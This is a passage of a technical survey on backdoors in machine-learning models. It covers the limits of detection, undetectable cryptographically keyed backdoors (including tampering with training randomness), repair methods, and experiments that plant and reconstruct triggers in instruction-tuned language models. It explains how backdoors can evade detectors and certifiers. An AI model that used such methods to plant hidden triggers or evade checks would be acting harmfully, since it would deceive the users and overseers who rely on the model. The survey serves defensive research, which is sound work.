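In the face-recognition attack that uses reading glasses as the trigger, the trigger is harder to certify against than the inserted training images. A vote among a few hundred submodels could in principle survive 50 inserted images, but the glasses change many pixels by large amounts. The certifier would have to prove that no change of that size, anywhere in the image, affects the prediction, and a network with that property might struggle to tell faces apart.

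An attack outside the certified limits may still fail, because a certificate is only a lower bound. On MNIST, Weber and colleagues' smoothed networks correctly labelled 41.2 percent of the marked images that had fooled an ordinary network, but could certify only 23.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of PECAN without the evasion proofs, in which the submodels just vote. It caught 74.5 percent of the altered malware, compared with 33.6 percent for an undefended detector, but it has no guarantee against a different trigger.

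## Limits on detecting a backdoor

The definitions so far concern whether a prediction survives an attack. Detection is the separate problem of determining whether an attack has happened. A vote among submodels can protect a prediction without showing whether anyone poisoned the training set, and a user who correctly detects a backdoor may still lack a usable classifier.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

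*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, attack and no attack, which are equally likely. If there is no attack, all m training examples come from the clean distribution D, which here covers inputs and labels together. An attack replaces D, with probability η for each example, by a second distribution, D_b, chosen by the adversary. The detector sees the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether there was an attack, which a random guess gets wrong half the time.

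In their impossibility theorem, the detector has more help than this. It sees the whole training set and knows D exactly, though not D_b. D and D_b must also be very different, with a total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event) of at least 1 − β for some small β. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50 percent, however large the training set is.

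Suppose D is uniform over 10^12 possible examples. The adversary secretly picks a random list of 10^9 of them and draws every training example from that list. Anyone who had the list would easily notice the attack, because only 0.1 percent of clean examples would be on it. To a detector without the list, each poisoned example looks like a random draw from all 10^12, and the only clue is that the same example may appear twice. Among 1,000 examples, the chance of a repeat is about 0.05 percent. Averaged over the possible lists, the detector is therefore wrong almost half the time, so there is at least one list for which it is wrong that often, even though the adversary has replaced the entire training set. Repeats become likely only when the number of training examples, m, approaches the square root of the list's length. Here, an error rate of 10 percent requires about 40,000 training examples.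 When the number of possible examples is infinite, the adversary can make the list as long as it likes.

Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for several datasets, with β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10 percent. A detector would need at least about 10^5 examples for a table of heart disease records, 10^942 for MNIST digits and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Detection is easy when there are few possible examples, because the detector can compare how often each one occurs with how often it should. If there are ten possible examples and the adversary replaces 10 percent of the data, about 26,500 training examples are enough for the same error rate.

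The figures for images count every arrangement of pixels as a possible example, and they apply to a detector that must work for every clean distribution. In the proof, D is uniform, so the images are noise and the labels are independent of them. D_b also need not contain a working trigger. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for all attacks on all data, but not one for a known kind of trigger in photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept this and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. Partition and vote gives valid certificates for every D and every attack within its budget without detecting anything, so they go too far when they also say that their result shows why certified defences cannot work against a capable attacker in general.

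Someone who knew D and D_b exactly could build the best possible detector. Pichler and colleagues prove that, for a given set of distributions, a detector with enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to it if and only if out-of-distribution detection is PAC learnable for those distributions. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing data that do not come from D.

They also criticize how researchers test detectors. Almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models, so their false alarm rates on clean models are unknown. A detector that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score on such a test.

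### Triggers as features

Detection is also hard for real photographs, which are far from uniform noise. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted pictures of hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". A network trained on these images tends to label other things with hats as cats. But a dataset that nobody tampered with could also happen to contain many cats in hats, and a detector that sees only the training set has to give the same answer in both cases.

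Some features act as triggers without any tampering. Adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 photograph makes an ordinary network more likely to label it "deer", much as a tennis ball misleads ImageNet networks. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial unless the defender makes further assumptions. They identify the assumptions behind four kinds of defence.

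| Defence | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection in a network's internal features | Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones | An adversary who knows the defence plants examples that blend in |
| Search for a particular kind of trigger | The trigger has a certain size or shape | The adversary uses something else, such as a hat |
| Removal of examples that do not help on clean data | Poisoned examples never improve clean accuracy | Correctly labelled poisoned examples can improve it |
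| Partition and vote | Features shared by many examples are enough for accuracy | Some useful features occur in only a few examples |

They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a network's average output on examples with some feature when k other examples with that feature were in its training set. The output measures how strongly the network favours the example's label. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. An effective trigger must be strong at some k, because the output on examples with the trigger has to rise from low to high as the adversary adds more of them to the training set. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

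Khaddaj and colleagues tested a detection method on eight backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the poisoned data to estimate how training examples affect one another's predictions. They then removed the most suspicious 10 percent of the data, or 20 percent in one case. Before removal, accuracy on images containing the backdoor trigger ranged from 10.7 to 75.6 percent. Afterwards, it was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

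The assumption failed at first in one test with 5 percent of the data poisoned. Random halves of the training set already contained so many marked images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30 percent of the data fixed the problem. A defender who does not know the size of the attack would have to try several subset sizes, each of which requires training many networks.

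### A game about recognizing triggers

An adversary who supplies the finished model has more freedom than one who only poisons data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this adversary with a game in which the defender has to recognize a trigger when it arrives. In this game, a trigger is a single input rather than a rule for altering inputs.

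1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D and an original classifier h from the class H.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier h* from H. It must disagree with h at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives h with a fresh random input, or h* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right in the first case and rejecting in the second.

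The defender has a complete description of the classifier it receives and can draw more inputs from D, but it can label them only with this classifier. H is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose h before seeing x*. Suppose each classifier in H labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0, and D is uniform. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose an h that labels x* as 1 and an h* that labels some other random input as 1 instead. Whether the defender received h or h*, it would see a classifier that labels one random input 1, along with an input that the classifier almost certainly labels 0, so it could only guess which classifier it had. The attacker would in effect be removing an existing backdoor instead of adding one.

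If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best possible confidence depends on d, the VC dimension of H. That confidence is 1 minus an amount of order dε, and never less than one half. The defender wins by predicting the suspicious input's label from other inputs. Suppose d = 10 and ε = 0.01 percent. The defender draws 2,000 inputs, labels them with the classifier it was given, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the suspicious input's label. The chance that the sample includes any input on which h and h* disagree is at most 20 percent. The defender repeats this procedure many times and rejects if most predictions differ from the classifier's label. By the explicit bound in the proof, it loses at most about 1.5 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues adapted this argument from the vote that Hanneke and colleagues use against targeted poisoning, which is why dε resembles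 the earlier rate dη.

No strategy can do much better. The attacker can use a distribution like the one in Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound, with one common input and about d rare ones of probability ε each, and choose h's labels at random. When the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker changes only the trigger's label. The defender then sees a random labelling and a random rare input whether or not there is a backdoor, so it loses about half the time in these cases.

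The defender's learning algorithm can take exponential time, but if H has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable once ε is small enough. The converse is false, as Christiano and colleagues show with a class of 2^n random functions on n-bit strings. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all strings, so the attacker has no h* close enough to h, and the defender wins without doing anything. No efficient algorithm can learn such a class, because random labels have no pattern. The example is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a natural class has the same property.

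Decision trees are a more natural case where defending takes less work than learning. A decision tree tests one bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. With uniform inputs, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than 0.05 percent of inputs to leaves more than 20 steps deep. If h and h* disagree at x*, they also disagree on every input that matches x* on all the bits either tree tests there. When ε is 2^−42, the two trees must together test at least 42 bits on x*, so if h reaches a leaf within 20 steps, h* needs at least 22. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf of h more than 20 steps deep. This defense needs no learning and evaluates the tree only once.

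Defence is computationally infeasible for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation means efficiently rewriting circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when h and h* differ on only one of the 2^n possible inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win that game.

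### Undetectable backdoors and certification

In that game the defender at least receives a suspicious input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who has only a model from an outside provider and wants to know whether it has a backdoor. Their backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can change the model's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. They prove results for two kinds of tester:

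- If one-way functions exist, any training method has a backdoored version that is undetectable to testers who can only query the model. Even with query access to the original model as well, no efficient tester can find a single input on which the two differ.
- For two methods that train networks with one hidden layer on random features, a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers who see all the weights and the training data. One result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and the other assumes that a problem called planted clique is hard on average.

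In the second result, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verifies the computation therefore also has to verify where the random numbers came from.

These theorems limit what anyone can certify about a given model. Suppose a training method always returned evasion-robust classifiers but also had an undetectable backdoored version. The backdoored classifiers would have an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient procedure could tell them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that is never wrong could not certify the backdoored classifiers, so it would also fail on nearly all the robust ones. Evasion certificates can still work for other training methods. If they regularly succeed at some radius for a given method, that method has no backdoor within that radius that is undetectable to testers who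 see the weights.

An undetectable backdoor does not always let its owner do something that others cannot. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They prove a stronger separation between what can be done with and without a key for some deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input. The key to their backdoor reveals pairs of different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

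The honest and backdoored networks are also statistically close. If the first layer turns n numbers into k, the total variation distance between their distributions is of order √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors. When k is much smaller than n, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Honest networks also contain such pairs, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove that anyone had planted it.

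### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest randomized smoothing of the test input. This protects against triggers much smaller than the noise, and accuracy falls little if the true labels vary smoothly. But a provider who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it reduces accuracy.

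Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, correct the output on a suspicious input by querying the model at inputs far from it. Suppose the true label of x is 3x + 2, but a backdoored model outputs 50 at x = 4, where the correct answer is 14. The user ignores that output and queries the model at two random points, say 6 and 9. The model outputs 20 and 29, and the line through these two points gives 14 at x = 4. If the backdoor affects 1 percent of inputs, at most 2 percent of such pairs include an affected point, so the median of the estimates from 25 random pairs is almost certain to be right.

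The general method works for inputs with n coordinates that are uniform over a bounded convex set. It picks two points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting every input near its target, since this has little effect on the model's overall accuracy. Corrupting a large share of the whole distribution, however, would reduce accuracy enough for the user to notice. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the user needs no new labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

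However, small errors grow when the method extends the line to the suspicious input. The method guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal one only if the model is within δ/(20n) of a linear rule on most inputs, where n is the number of coordinates. For n = 100 and δ = 1, that distance is 0.0005. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth in errors and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer.

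Security here means that the repaired model is nearly the same as one drawn from a fixed distribution of clean models, which does not depend on the model the provider supplied. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this canonicalization. It is compatible with undetectability because the procedure treats honest and backdoored models alike. Their guarantees assume nothing about the supplied model except its average accuracy, which the user can test, but they require the true labels to have a known form. The guarantees cover labels close to a linear function or a polynomial, and a class of functions of bits that includes shallow decision trees, but no comparable guarantee is known for the labels of photographs.

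In canonicalization, the distribution and the true labels come from nature, and the attacker may choose the input. These assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the defendability game, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe a newer approach by another group, called testable sanitization. Given a classifier that is supposed to be evasion robust on most inputs, an efficient algorithm either rejects it or returns a similar classifier that really is robust. The method works for any distribution but reduces the guaranteed radius by a factor of roughly √n.

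### Reconstructing a trigger rule from examples

The cryptographic results need an attacker who controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot plant a trigger rule that the defender is unable to learn. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training procedure receives inputs x_1, x_2, ... drawn from some distribution, the values V(x_1), V(x_2), ..., and nothing else that depends on V. It produces a model that gives a particular response to triggers and behaves normally otherwise.

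The proof uses the resulting model to predict V(x), by running it on x and checking whether it gives the attacker's response. If the backdoor works, this prediction is usually right, so the attacker's training procedure is a learning algorithm for V. A defender with as many labelled observations from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally good rule for recognizing triggers. For example, if the attacker's model responds to 95 percent of triggers and 2 percent of other inputs, the defender can expect to miss 5 percent of triggers and wrongly flag 2 percent of other inputs. It also follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient attacker can install it this way. Basing V on a secret key makes no difference, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

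Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed phrase, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognize triggers, using equally many labelled examples. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 50 percent.

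| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many of the training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. With only 16 numbers, this rule is not hard in the cryptographic sense, but the gradient-based training that both sides used fails to learn it.

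The same pattern held for published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 86 and 84 percent for sentence structure, 79 and 80 percent for writing style, and 90 and 88 percent for word statistics. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but their rules were about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

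The assumption that the defender has labelled triggers is a strong one. They might come from an investigation after an incident, or from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Kaneko also tried obtaining them from the backdoored model, with an existing method that searches for likely trigger strings. The triggers in this test were texts containing every string in a secret set. When the set had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the attacker's response, which a defender who has never seen the backdoor triggered would not know.

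The theorem also does not cover attackers who pass information through the planted inputs, for instance by optimizing them against a secret key. An adversary who can insert any examples, as in Add_b(S), can do this.

Kaneko's result is compatible with the cryptographic ones because the attackers have different powers and the defenders have different tasks. In the theorems of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the attacker edits the model or tampers with the random numbers used in training. In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the backdoored classifier directly, so it can use one that no efficient training procedure would find from labelled examples. Kaneko's defender has examples of triggers and wants a rule that recognizes new ones, while a client with an undetectably backdoored model has no triggers to learn from and is trying to find out whether any exist.
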